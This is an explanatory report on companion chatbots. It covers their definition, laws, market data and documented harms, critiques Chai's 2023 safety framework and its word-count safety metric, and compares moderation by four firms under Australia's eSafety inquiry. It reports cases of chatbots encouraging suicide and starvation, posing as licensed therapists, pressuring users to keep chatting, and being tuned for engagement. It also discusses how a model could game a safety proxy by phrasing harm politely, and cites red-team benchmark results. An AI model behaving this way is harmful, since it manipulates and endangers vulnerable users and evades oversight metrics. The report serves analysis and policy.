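# Safety Measures and Governance Practices of Companion Chatbot Developers

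## What are companion chatbots, and what can go wrong with them?

A companion chatbot is an AI system presented as a character with whom the user has a continuing social or emotional relationship. The character has a name and a personality, and often a face and a voice. It may play a friend, a girlfriend, a therapist or the villain of a television series. The character stays the same from day to day, and the service keeps a record of what the user has told it. People use a companion mainly for the conversation itself, whereas they use an ordinary assistant to get a task done.

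In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program that turned users' sentences back into questions, and people confided in it. In *Explaining companion chatbot*, Rijo (2026) traces the history from ELIZA to today's companion apps. Rijo adds that the companies behind these apps measure success by the depth and duration of the relationship, so they have a reason to design conversations that never quite end.

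Legislators have had to define companion chatbots more exactly. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers any AI system that converses in ordinary language, adapts its replies to the user much as a person would, and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by showing human traits and keeping up a relationship over many conversations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, video-game bots that can only discuss the game, and voice-activated speakers that do not sustain a relationship. New York's law is narrower. Rijo explains that it applies to a system that retains information across sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters.

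ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers as a general assistant, may meet these tests. It adapts to the user and can keep up a warm exchange for months. California's exception for productivity tools covers only bots that people use for nothing else, and people use ChatGPT for more than that. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) describes users who prompt it to take on a personality and act as a companion. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to machines*, surveyed Australian children for eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, and found that 49% of those who had used ChatGPT had used it for something personal, such as getting health advice or talking about their feelings. It is still unsettled whether the law covers ChatGPT, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) expects uncertainty over general-purpose products to continue. Under New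 York's test, much would depend on whether ChatGPT asks about the user's feelings unprompted.

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a different kind of borderline product. According to the investment firm a16z, xAI added companion avatars to Grok in July 2025, including Ani, an anime character with sexual options. These avatars are companions by any definition, but the rest of Grok looks like an assistant, and the same person can use it to look up the news and then flirt with Ani.

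Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, in JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), concludes that policy cannot meaningfully separate the two groups, because the risks come from the underlying technology and from design features they share. That seems right for the worst harms. Still, people do use the products somewhat differently. In the Australian survey 43% of companion users had used one socially, to hang out, role-play or flirt, against 28% of assistant users, while assistant users more often wanted advice. (Only 77 children stand behind the companion figures.)

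### From a message to a reply

Suppose a user has spent some weeks talking to a character called Theo, and types that nobody at school talked to her again today.

The app sends the line to the company's servers, where a filter may check it. The simplest kind is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases that trigger a block or a warning. Another kind, a classifier, sorts text or images into categories such as "self-harm" or "allowed", and can detect meaning that no single word conveys. A blocklist would almost certainly let the line about school through, but a classifier might flag it, depending on where the company has set the threshold.

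The service then assembles the text for the language model, the trained system that produces the character's replies. By itself, the model keeps nothing from one exchange to the next, so the service has to supply everything each time. It starts with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. This usually includes the description of Theo that the firm or another user wrote. The service then adds facts saved from earlier talks (she has a dog, she changed schools in March), the latest stretch of conversation and her new message. Theo stays consistent because the model receives his description and these saved facts each time. With a different description and no saved facts, the same model would play someone else, and one model can play millions of characters.

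The model continues the text with words that are statistically likely to follow. JCOTS notes that even its developers cannot know in advance what it will produce, so some services check the model's reply as well as the user's message. Some also use a reward model, which scores replies, to train the language model or to choose among several candidate replies. For example, one candidate might suggest that she talk to a teacher she trusts, while another assures her that she doesn't need those people because she has Theo. A reward model trained to penalise isolating replies would score the first higher, but it could well score the second higher if it were trained on what keeps users chatting.

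If the chosen reply passes the last filter, it appears on her screen, and the service saves her message and the reply in the conversation log. The service uses this log for the character's memory and can also use it for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on selected data to change how it behaves. Three of the four firms that answered questions for eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reported fine-tuning on users' past conversations, so what she types to Theo may later affect how a stranger's character replies.

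Actual services skip or reorder some of these steps. Chub AI, for instance, told eSafety that it did not use tools to detect sexual or self-harm material in its models' outputs. Firms also do not build most of the models themselves. They reported that proprietary models made up about 44% of the models in use at Chai, 33% at Character.AI, 17% at Nomi and none at Chub AI in the third quarter of 2025, though eSafety did not test these figures. The other models came from outside companies or open-source communities, and a firm that uses such a model may not know what data went into it.

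### The firms and their market

Character.AI is the largest of the specialist firms. Two former Google researchers founded it in 2021 and opened it to the public the next year. Its main attraction was characters written by users. Rijo reports that it had more than 20 million monthly users and 18 million characters in May 2026. Its parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy five months later.

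The company Luka released Replika in 2017. The app grew out of a model that Luka's founder had trained on the old messages of a friend who had died. Each user gets a single companion, an animated figure in a room the user can furnish. The companion keeps a "diary". *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), a close inspection of five popular apps, observes that the diary strengthens the illusion that the character is active while the app is closed.

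Nomi, made by Glimpse.AI, also centres on a one-to-one relationship. Users describe the companion they want in free text, and subscribers can create several and put them in a group chat. The company told eSafety it had seven staff in total.

Chai, from Chai Research, offers a public feed of characters to choose from. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) puts its downloads from Google's app store at 10 million. Chub AI is a smaller service that runs entirely on models from open-source communities. Chub AI withdrew from Australia on 1 October 2025. Both services let users switch explicit material on or off.

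Companions are a secondary product for xAI and Meta. xAI offers Ani and other avatars in Grok, and Meta offers AI characters, some made by users, in Instagram and its messaging apps alongside its own assistant.

The number of active companion apps has grown very fast, from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025, according to Rauh and colleagues. The last figure comes from the analytics firm Appfigures, which, Rijo explains, counted only apps that earn revenue. Deepsee.io, a firm that checks the quality of advertising space, counted 4,346, so estimates of the market's size vary widely by source. By July 2025 customers had spent $221 million over about 220 million downloads, only about a dollar per download, and a tenth of the apps earned 89% of the revenue.

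It is harder to say how many people use them. Herbert and colleagues surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. Of these, 8% had ever used a companion chatbot and 4% had used one in the past four weeks, while 78% had ever used an assistant. Character.AI was the most used companion, at 5%. Nationally, 8% would be around 200,000 children. Use was higher among children with a diagnosed mental health condition (17%) and among teenagers who were gay, bisexual or otherwise sexually diverse (27%, though from a group of only 96). Fewer than half the parents of companion users knew their child used one. The researchers recruited the children through their parents, from an online panel, so some children may not have reported their use, and the true share could be higher.

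An American survey of 1,060 teenagers, which Rauh and colleagues cite, found that 72% had used an AI companion. Much of the gap between the American and Australian results is probably due to different definitions, because the Australian researchers counted a product as a companion only if its maker marketed it as one.

### Five kinds of risk

Examples of harm from companion chatbots are easier to find than figures on how common it is. JCOTS found documented cases of serious harm among both adults and minors, but little evidence so far that could establish causes across a whole population. The Australian survey does provide rates, but they rely on children's reports of their own experiences, and most questions about bad experiences covered companions and assistants together. Assistants have about ten times as many users, so they dominate those numbers.

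**Sexual content reaching minors.** In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges in a lawsuit that Stories, a feature still available to them, let minors set up explicit and romantic scenarios between characters. No court has yet ruled on a claim like this. In a survey of Australian teenagers, 4% of those who had used an AI assistant or companion said it had chatted with them about kissing or sex, and 3% said it had shared a sexual image or video. The researchers could not tell how many had asked for this content.

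**Encouragement of self-harm.** Rauh and colleagues cite a 2023 press report that a chatbot on Chai had encouraged a man to end his life. The evidence for this risk consists mainly of such cases, several of which are now the subject of lawsuits. They show that chatbots can encourage self-harm, but not how often this happens or how much the chatbot contributed to a death. The closest survey figure covers a much broader range of harm. About 4% of the Australian children who had used these tools said one had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body, which could mean a crash diet or an overdose.

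**Emotional dependence.** Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the breakdown as closely tied to his sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI character. His death led to the Garcia lawsuit against the company. Among the Australian children who had used an assistant or companion, 8% said it had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, and 5% said it had suggested it was the only one who understood them. These answers describe the products' behavior rather than children's dependence on them. Research on dependence has found correlations between chatbot use and emotional harm, JCOTS reports, but these don't show whether heavy use makes people worse off or people who are already struggling use chatbots more.

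**Deception about being human or qualified.** Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies in May 2026 over a character that posed as a licensed psychiatrist. Court papers from a Texas case, summarised by Rijo, list subtler cues that suggest a human is present: typing indicators, pauses that imitate a person writing, and voices that say "um". On Linky, another companion app, Rauh and colleagues received unprompted messages from senders who might have been people or AI characters. Anyone can check an app for features like these, so there is little doubt that they exist, but lawsuits and app inspections cannot show how many users they deceive.

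**Exposure of intimate data.** When Character.AI went up for sale in bankruptcy, state attorneys general objected that its data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them minors'. The company replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that adults' histories would move to the buyer with the platform, but under-18 accounts would not. The sale still needed the court's approval, at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December 2026. In this case, the company offered private conversations to a buyer rather than leaking them. The survey suggests what such records may contain: 12% of the children who had used an assistant or companion had told it things they had told nobody else, and 20% had uploaded photos of themselves or their friends.

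### What users say they gain

Companies advertise companion chatbots as good for people. Replika's store page, for example, promises better mental well-being. Some users agree, and their reports matter because restricting these chatbots removes their benefits as well as their harms.

*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) used a language model to sort 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. The writer reported a clear net benefit in 25.4% of the posts and a clear net harm in 3.0%; most of the others did not address the question. The sample is skewed towards people who are happy with the relationship, since those who came to regret it have less reason to stay and post. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. If those users are right about the cause, even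 3% would be a large number of people on a service with millions of users.

Among the Australian children who had used an assistant or companion, 85% said it had made them feel something positive at least some of the time, and 45% had felt liked, valued or accepted. Nearly half (47%) had also felt something negative, most often confusion. One in ten had used it to talk without being judged. Of those with a diagnosed mental health condition, 39% had asked it for advice about their mental health. A rule that bars children, or a filter that ends any conversation about self-harm, would also affect these children.

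## What does a companion firm's published safety framework contain?

A safety framework is a document that sets out a firm's safety principles, procedures and checks. Companion firms rarely publish one. Four people at Chai Research, including its chief executive, William Beauchamp, published one in June 2023 as a short research paper with a formula and a chart.

*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) describes the service at a time when every character ran on a version of GPT-J, a small open language model, that had been given extra training on novels and other literature. Chai has since changed its models and several of its procedures, so the paper is now mainly of historical interest, but it remains one of the few public accounts of what a companion firm meant by safety and how it tried to measure it.

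### Three pillars, and where they came from

Lu and colleagues sort their principles into three pillars. Content safeguarding means getting the chatbots to give replies that fit human values and put no user at risk. Stability and robustness means that the system behaves predictably even when conversations differ from its training data or someone tries to trick it. Operational transparency and traceability means that the company running the system, but not the public, can observe, audit and track what it does.

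They arrived at these pillars by merging the principles of three much larger firms and changing some of them. They credit DeepMind with the trio of specification, robustness and assurance, citing *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), but that paper contains only specification and robustness. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini added assurance, roughly the monitoring and control of a system while it runs, in a 2018 post announced by *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Chai's traceability pillar is close to assurance in this sense.

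Chai's framework takes privacy, security, fairness, transparency and accountability from Meta. Its summary of Meta's principles omits "Robustness & Safety", a pillar in Facebook (2021), which was published before the company changed its name. Facebook's version of accountability also involved people outside the company. Users could appeal many decisions to remove content, and an independent Oversight Board could make binding rulings on the hardest ones. Chai's framework gives no one outside the firm such a role.

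OpenAI's contribution is harder to trace because the reference is only a person's name and the word "link". Two months before the framework appeared, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) committed the company to seeking feedback from external experts before each release. It also set a minimum age of 18, or 13 with a parent's approval. Chai's paper includes no similar commitments and does not mention children.

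### Screening a new character

The most concrete procedure in the framework concerns new characters. In 2023 a Chai user made one by choosing keywords such as "bubbly" or "intelligent", adding a name and uploading a picture. Before other users could find the character, Chai ran a test on it:

1. The system took thousands of stored conversations from its logs.
2. It gave each one to the new character, as though the character had been taking part, and collected the character's replies.
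3. An automatic classifier scored these replies for safety.
4. If the scores suggested that the character might not be safe enough, Chai discarded it.

A separate classifier blocked unsafe images.

This is a sensible design because it tests what a character does. A boyfriend character built from the harmless-looking keywords "devoted" and "protective" might still respond to a lonely user by disparaging her friends. A moderator who read only the keywords would miss that. Running the character through a few thousand real conversations has a fair chance of exposing the problem, provided the classifier can recognise it.

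This test can miss rare failures. If the classifier finds nothing wrong with 3,000 test replies from a character, the character's true failure rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, by the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of tests). Chai had about 2 million conversations a day. If one in a thousand went wrong, that would be 2,000 bad conversations daily with characters that had passed. The stored conversations also came from chats with other characters, so they may not resemble what people will say to the tested character after a month.

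The test also took place only once, before release. Lu and colleagues report that Chai frequently retrained the base model on recent conversations from different parts of the world to keep up with changes in what users talked about. A character that passed the test could therefore be running on a noticeably different model two months later, but the paper does not mention screening existing characters again.

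They also don't report how often the classifier was wrong, what score a character needed to pass, or how many characters Chai discarded, so readers can't judge the screening. Discarding one character in ten would make it a substantial filter, but discarding one in a hundred thousand would probably make it close to a formality.

### Training, ratings and logs

For the safety of the base model, the framework relies on a paper that Chai had published two months earlier, *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) collected Chai users' rewrites of characters' replies, removed any that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, and trained the model on the rest. They checked the result with a different classifier, which is good practice because a model trained to satisfy one filter may simply have learned that filter's blind spots. Across 10,000 replies from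 each model, the average safety score was 50.5% for the original model and 70.2% for the one with the most safety training.

That is better evidence than anything in the framework itself. However, *Safer Conversational AI* lists only hate, sexual content and violence, with some subtypes, as the categories the filter checked. The omission of self-harm matters a great deal for a companion service, because a rewrite that gently encouraged a user to hurt herself could have gone into the "safe" training data.

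Under stability and robustness, Lu and colleagues also include users' ratings of replies, which Chai fed into its reward model. This is an odd safety measure, because Irvine, Boubert and colleagues had built that model to predict which replies would keep a user chatting. In their paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), it lengthened conversations by up to 70%. Lu and colleagues argue that ratings bring the system closer to users' preferences. That may be true, but users may well prefer replies that are bad for them.

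The procedures for this pillar also fall short of its definition. Lu and colleagues define robustness to include resistance to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make the system fail. Retraining on ordinary conversations does little to prepare a model for these attacks. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, would be the obvious procedure, but Chai's framework doesn't include it, even though Facebook had described its own red team two years earlier.

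The traceability pillar comes down to logging. Chai stored every exchange on what the paper calls a private and secure server. If a user flagged a reply, staff could go back through the whole conversation to see what had led up to it. They also reviewed exchanges periodically, though Lu and colleagues do not state how often, or how many. (The logs were not entirely private. Irvine and colleagues had released 50 million partial conversations, in anonymised form, three months before.)

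Despite these gaps, the framework deserves some credit for naming the model and setting out procedures in an order that another firm could copy. Without Chai's account of how it first screened its characters, readers could not point out that it did not rescreen them. OpenAI's statement from the same spring refers to "rigorous testing" and "broad safety and monitoring systems", which are hard to dispute or check.

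### A score made of words

Lu and colleagues concede that it is hard to define a single measure of a chatbot's safety, and they offer theirs as a proxy. It is the share of all words in a day's conversations that appear in a dictionary of "not safe for work" words. The dictionary follows four categories from OpenAI's moderation tool: hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence. In symbols:

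$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(w_n \in V)$$

Here *N* is the number of words in the day's conversations, *w*ₙ is the *n*th word and *V* is the dictionary. The term after the summation sign is 1 if the word is in the dictionary and 0 if it isn't, so the formula gives the fraction of words that are flagged. Lu and colleagues call this a safety score, although a lower value is better.

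Chai launched the platform on 5 May 2022. According to the paper, the score improved significantly after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023. Lu and colleagues show the improvements in a chart but do not give figures in the text or explain what changed in each update. They conclude from these improvements that "our model is safe to be deployed in real-world settings".

The size of such an improvement can be estimated from the paper's figures of two million conversations a day and about 500 words per conversation, which come to a billion words a day. If 1% of those words were in the dictionary (an assumed share, chosen to keep the numbers round), Chai's users and characters would exchange 10 million flagged words a day. An update that halved that share would remove 5 million of them and appear as a steep drop on the chart.

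In late March 2023, the newspaper La Libre reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide six weeks into conversations with Eliza, a Chai character, about his despair over the climate. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, Eliza replied, "We will live together, as one person, in paradise," according to The Markup's *In AI We (Don't) Trust* (2023).

No plausible dictionary of unsafe words contains any of those nine, so the reply scores zero. It also slightly improves the day's score, because it adds nine words to the total and none to the flagged count.

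After the death, Chai told La Libre that users with suicidal thoughts would start receiving a message saying "If you have suicidal thoughts, do not hesitate to seek help." A dictionary that covers self-harm would presumably include the word "suicidal", so one of the message's eleven words, or 9%, would count against the platform. By Chai's measure, this message would be far less safe than the one inviting a man to paradise.

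The same thing happens with the user's messages, because the formula counts everyone's words. A user who writes at length about wanting to die makes the score worse, however well the character responds, and the score improves if she gives up and closes the app.

Consensual fiction between adults also scores badly. A 500-word conversation with a love scene might easily contain 25 dictionary words, or 5%, which is five times the assumed average. A violent crime story could reach the same rate. Some of this material does matter for safety, since Chai could not reliably tell whether the reader was an adult. But a large part of the 5 million missing words could come from love scenes between adults becoming milder, which would improve the chart greatly without making anyone safer.

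A better dictionary would not solve the problem, because the score averages over an enormous amount of harmless chat. If 1,000 conversations a day contained explicit advice on how to die, and the dictionary caught ten words in each, those 10,000 words would be 0.001% of the day's total. The line on the chart would look the same whether Chai eliminated these conversations or let their number double.

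The score could serve as an alarm for sudden, widespread failures, but it does not measure whether users are safe. It takes few resources to compute, covers all of the traffic, and does not require anyone to read private conversations. If an update caused the characters to start using slurs, or to turn explicit with everyone, the ratio would probably jump within a day.

This mistake is a specification problem, a term used by Leike and colleagues, whose paper Chai cites, for cases where the reward an AI agent sees differs from a hidden function that captures what the researchers actually want. They built simple grid-based games to test for such problems. In one, the agent earns its reward by reaching a goal, and the quickest route involves pushing a box into a spot from which it can never be moved back. The visible reward does not discourage this. If Chai picked its updates by the word ratio,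 the ratio would be the visible reward and the welfare of its users the hidden function. A model that learned to say terrible things politely would score very well on the ratio.

### What Chai could have measured instead

A reply has to be judged in context. Eliza's sentence would be harmless in a fantasy romance and is alarming only because of what the man had just written.

Researchers now use language models to make such judgments on a large scale. *DialogGuard* (Luo, 2025) uses them to grade replies from 0 to 2 on five kinds of harm, including mental manipulation and psychological harm. On a human-labelled dataset, setups with several judges were more accurate than either a single judge or methods that used no language model.

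*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) goes further by following whole 20-turn conversations with simulated users in a suicidal crisis. At each turn, a judging model rates how much danger the user is in and whether the chatbot has recognised it. It also checks the reply for nine harmful behaviors, such as validating harmful beliefs or glorifying suicide, and for seven protective ones. The model would very likely flag the paradise reply for at least one harmful behavior, and it would count a referral to a helpline as protective. Its judgments can be wrong. Six experts reviewed the definitions of these categories, which supports the definitions but doesn't establish that the model applies them correctly.

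It would be unfair to expect all of this from a small firm in June 2023, but Chai could have reported two more useful figures without it. The first is the share of replies that a classifier flagged, which would at least have separated the characters' words from the users'. Chai already ran a classifier over the replies of every new character, and in *Safer Conversational AI* it had scored 10,000 replies from each model. The second is the number of replies users flagged per million conversations, since Chai kept the full record of each conversation. Measuring harm directly would have required asking some users how they were doing, but either figure would have been closer to a measure of harm than a count of words.

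### Before, after and no comparison

Even if the word ratio were a good measure, the chart could not establish that Chai's updates had lowered it. Lu and colleagues compare the platform before and after each update, without a control group of users who stayed on the old version. Over ten months on a growing app, the ratio could also fall because new users were less interested in erotica or because a popular explicit character disappeared. A sharp drop on the day of an update would be fairly good evidence that the update caused it, but a slow decline over the following weeks would be weak evidence.

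Chai knew how to run controlled experiments because it regularly did so for purposes other than safety. Irvine and colleagues split new users into groups of at least 10,000 and gave only one group the reward model. *Safer Conversational AI* describes a test of five models, each assigned to a separate group of new users. Both experiments mainly measured whether people kept chatting or came back to the app. The company's evidence on safety was a before-and-after chart, which suggests that retention was a higher priority.

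The firm itself compiled the dictionary, computed the score, read the random sample of conversations that it describes as adhering well to modern safety standards, and declared the model safe. Without the dictionary or the daily figures, nobody else can repeat the calculation. *Safer Conversational AI* also gives the average length of a reply as "X" tokens, apparently an unfilled placeholder, which suggests that nobody outside the firm read the papers carefully.

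Journalists from Motherboard, Vice's technology site, ran one outside test of the app at around the time of the last claimed improvement, after Eliza's case became public. The AI Incident Database carries an extract from their report. Beauchamp had sent them a picture of a new crisis feature, in which a character answered a question about suicide with a hotline. When the journalists explicitly asked for help with dying, the app still gave them methods and named poisons. The test shows that a model could improve on Chai's score and remain dangerous to someone who asked for such help, but not how often ordinary users saw these replies, because the journalists were trying to make the app fail. The framework, published some weeks later, mentions neither the test nor the death.

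Chai's approach has changed since then. In an April 2025 letter on the U.S. Senate (2025) website, senators asked Beauchamp to explain in writing how the company protected minors, which the framework does not address. Later that year, Chai told eSafety that it tracked how often users were in conversations on prohibited topics, a better unit of measurement than the word. However, it used none of the outside safety frameworks that the regulator listed.

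Reducing the share of sexual and violent words would make little sense as a goal for the present service. *Chai AI*, a guide for parents and users from the regulator eSafety, describes the app as uncensored and warns that sexual and violent themes may come up unprompted. Chai Research's *Safety Center*, the company's current public account of its safeguards, lists age checks, real-time scanning of users' messages for self-harm, and referrals to crisis services. None of these was in the 2023 framework, and the page gives no figures on how well they work.

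## How do firms moderate characters, messages and replies?

Companion chatbot firms use several layers of moderation. They can filter the data used to train a model, restrict the characters users create, check users' messages and the model's replies, act on reports, have staff review difficult cases, and ban accounts. Each layer misses some problems, so safety depends largely on whether the next layer catches them.

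Chai's 2023 paper describes some of these layers at one firm, but the best comparison between firms comes from a compulsory inquiry in Australia. On 16 October 2025, the country's eSafety Commissioner sent notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and the maker of Nomi, requiring them to explain how they had protected children from July to September that year. The questions covered child sexual abuse material, pornography and self-harm content, including suicide and eating disorders. eSafety asked which tools each firm ran on which models, how many people worked on safety, and what the firm did about users who broke the rules.

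eSafety published summaries of the answers, withheld some details, and ran no technical tests to check them. A flattering answer could therefore be wrong without anyone noticing. The admissions are more reliable, because a firm has little reason to tell a regulator that it lacks a safeguard it really has. The inquiry also reveals little about harms outside its three categories, such as a character who turns a user against her friends.

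### Training data and new characters

A firm can first filter content when it trains a model. A model trained on few graphic descriptions of self-harm is less likely to produce them. Character.AI told eSafety that it had run classifiers over the training data for its under-18 model, and that all but one of its other proprietary models used the same data. Kentucky's lawsuit, however, describes models trained on "vast, uncurated internet data sets", according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Both accounts could be partly right, since a classifier removes only what it recognises, but outsiders can't inspect the data to find out.

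Chai reported similar filtering. Nomi's maker does no initial training, and Chub AI runs only models that other people trained, so both depend on other developers' choices. Even careful filtering has limits. eSafety notes that a model trained on harmless pictures of children and on adult pornography may still be able to generate abuse images. A language model also needs to have learned about suicide to recognise when a user alludes to it.

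Firms also restrict which characters users can create, share or find. Nomi blocks certain keywords and descriptions to stop users from creating companions who appear to be minors. It also doesn't let users share their characters, so a harmful character reaches only the user who made it. Chai removes a character from its public feed and default search if a classifier flags it as unsuitable for children. Chub AI told eSafety that it had blocked all explicit characters for Australian users from July 2025. But when Australians searched for some of these characters, they saw a message saying that the law restricted the content and adding "Please use a VPN", which would let them get around the block.

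TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* quotes Character.AI as saying that it removes characters that break its terms, both proactively and after user reports, and adds them to its blocklists. Its rules forbid characters that give medical advice. For *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) searched Character.AI for "therapist" and "psychiatrist" in January 2026 and found such characters. One had 1.3 million interactions and a profile that called it a licensed therapist. Another, a psychiatrist with 4.8 million interactions, offered to diagnose users. A blocklist of two or three words would have found both, so the company's problem here was enforcing its rules rather than detecting violations.

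Other characters are harder to judge from their profiles. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, tested characters on 16 platforms, including Character.AI and Chub AI. On each platform they took the 100 most popular characters and 100 random ones, and divided 5,000 questions among the characters in each group. The questions invited unsafe answers on subjects such as fraud, dangerous information and adult content, and an automated judge rated the replies. Characters who were cruel or were the user's enemy in the story gave more unsafe answers than others on the same platform.

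Wei and colleagues used features like these to train a program that predicts which characters are less safe. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 means flagging every unsafe character and no safe ones. They left characters with middling results out of the test, so the program would probably do worse on a full catalogue. It could still help a firm decide which characters to examine first. However, doctors, nurses and compassionate characters were among the safest in the study, so a program like this might well miss a compassionate therapist character that gives dangerous advice.

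### Four ways to check a message

A blocklist of banned words is fast, cheap and predictable, but a user can get past it by misspelling a word, and it may interrupt a student discussing the suicides in *Romeo and Juliet*. Chub AI relied entirely on a blocklist to stop users from requesting new child abuse material.

A classifier catches some harmful content that a blocklist misses, but it can still miss coded language or flag a joke as a threat. A firm that lowers the threshold for blocking stops more harmful messages but also more harmless ones. Character.AI told eSafety that it used classifiers on all its models and also used blocklists outside its under-18 service.

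Hash-matching works only on files. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* (CSAM means child sexual abuse material) explains that the software creates a digital fingerprint of an image and compares it with those of known abuse images. It can find a match even after someone has resized or compressed the picture. It cannot recognise abuse images that nobody has catalogued, including any that an AI model has just generated. For new images, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends separate classifiers. Google uses such classifiers, and specialist staff then confirm the results, according to Google's *What is CSAM?*.

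Character.AI ran PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching tool, on images users uploaded. Chub AI ran a detector from the internet company Cloudflare, along with its own tool, on some of its models. Chai doesn't allow users to upload images to chats. Nomi allows uploads but did no hash-matching, and told eSafety that users could not use an uploaded image to replicate someone's likeness. That restriction may limit what its image generator can produce, but it doesn't identify users who upload abuse images.

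Chai described another method, in which a classifier estimates the user's aim. If the aim appears to be self-harm or generating child abuse material, Chai replies with a different model trained to make clear that the message is inappropriate. An ordinary character's model receives the character's description and perhaps months of affectionate chat, which make a reply in character more likely. A separate model can avoid much of this influence, and the firm can improve its refusals without changing anyone's companion.

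Chai's refusing model runs only on messages that the classifier flags, so it cannot catch harmful messages that the classifier misses. If the classifier wrongly flags a message in a murder mystery role-play, the refusing model interrupts the story with an out-of-character reprimand. Chai told eSafety that it was still rolling out the refusal system for self-harm and child abuse material.

### How much the firms checked

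eSafety measured coverage as the share of a firm's models that had a check. Some models were out of scope because eSafety wouldn't expect a check on them, such as those that only turn text into speech.

| Firm | Models with checks on users' messages | Models with checks on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 100% | 89%; the other 11% were out of scope |
| Chai | 33%; no checks on 22%; a partner hosted 11% and checked messages there; 33% were out of scope | 22%; no checks on 11%; 67% were out of scope |
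| Chub AI | Child abuse material: 56%; self-harm and pornography: 0% | 0%; 11% were out of scope |
| Nomi | Child abuse material: 67%; self-harm and pornography: 50% | Child abuse material: 50%; self-harm: 17% or 83%; pornography: 33% or 67% |

Two of Nomi's figures are uncertain because eSafety reports them inconsistently. According to its main text, Nomi had no tools to check replies for self-harm on 17% of its models, and none for pornography on 33%. According to the description of the accompanying chart, Nomi *had* these tools on only 17% and 33% of its models, respectively. One version is presumably a mistake. Nomi's percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests that it ran six models. If so, the self-harm check was missing from either one model or five. The main text and the chart description agree on the figures for users' messages.

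These percentages don't show what share of conversations the firms checked, because some models handle far more traffic than others. Nomi's main proprietary model had no checks for pornography in replies, or for pornography or self-harm in messages. If most conversations ran on that model, checks on 50% of models could cover a very small share of chats.

Checks on replies matter because a harmless message can get a harmful answer. If a user writes that she feels ugly, her message contains nothing for a filter to block, so only a check on the reply can catch a character who agrees and tells her to stop eating. Chub AI had no such check and instead chose models that it believed were less likely to generate adult content. Chai used a reward model to steer replies from the models it hosted away from prohibited material, but its outside partner checked only users' messages. Character.AI reported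 using classifiers on the output of all its text, image and video models.

Wei and colleagues' test provides some outside evidence of how well such measures work. The characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Character.AI did better than most of the platforms and Chub AI worse. Even LoveScape, the safest, answered almost 39% of the questions unsafely. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content did so in response to 46% of the questions inviting it, and outright refusals were rare on nearly all the platforms. The questions were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would not see these rates. But Character.AI's characters still produced a good deal of unsafe material, even though its measures covered all its models.

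Some allegations about real conversations also suggest that moderation misses harmful replies. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, describes an unredacted version of Kentucky's lawsuit, filed in October 2026. It contains replies from 2025 in which one character told a user who felt bad about their appearance to starve, and another encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of these chats are unclear. If the transcripts are genuine, the replies got past whatever checks Character.AI was running at the time. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce this behavior the following day and couldn't. The company may have fixed the problem, but a few attempts by one reporter would be unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once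 in several thousand chats.

### Reports, moderators and bans

Users can report what the automated checks miss. eSafety asked each firm how many reports it had received worldwide in the three months and confirmed as breaches of its terms.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed reports: pornography | 3,164 | 504 | not in its terms | 0 |
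| Confirmed reports: child abuse material | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Confirmed reports: self-harm | 642 | 28 | not in its terms | 2 |

These figures do not show that Nomi was the safest of the four, because they depend on the number of users, how easy it is to report something, and what the firm prohibits. Chub AI's terms mentioned neither pornography nor self-harm, so reports about either could not count as breaches. All 47 of its reports concerned drawings and came from trusted flaggers (people or organisations with recognised expertise) rather than ordinary users. Nomi's characters are private, so usually the only person who can report a conversation is the user who wanted it.

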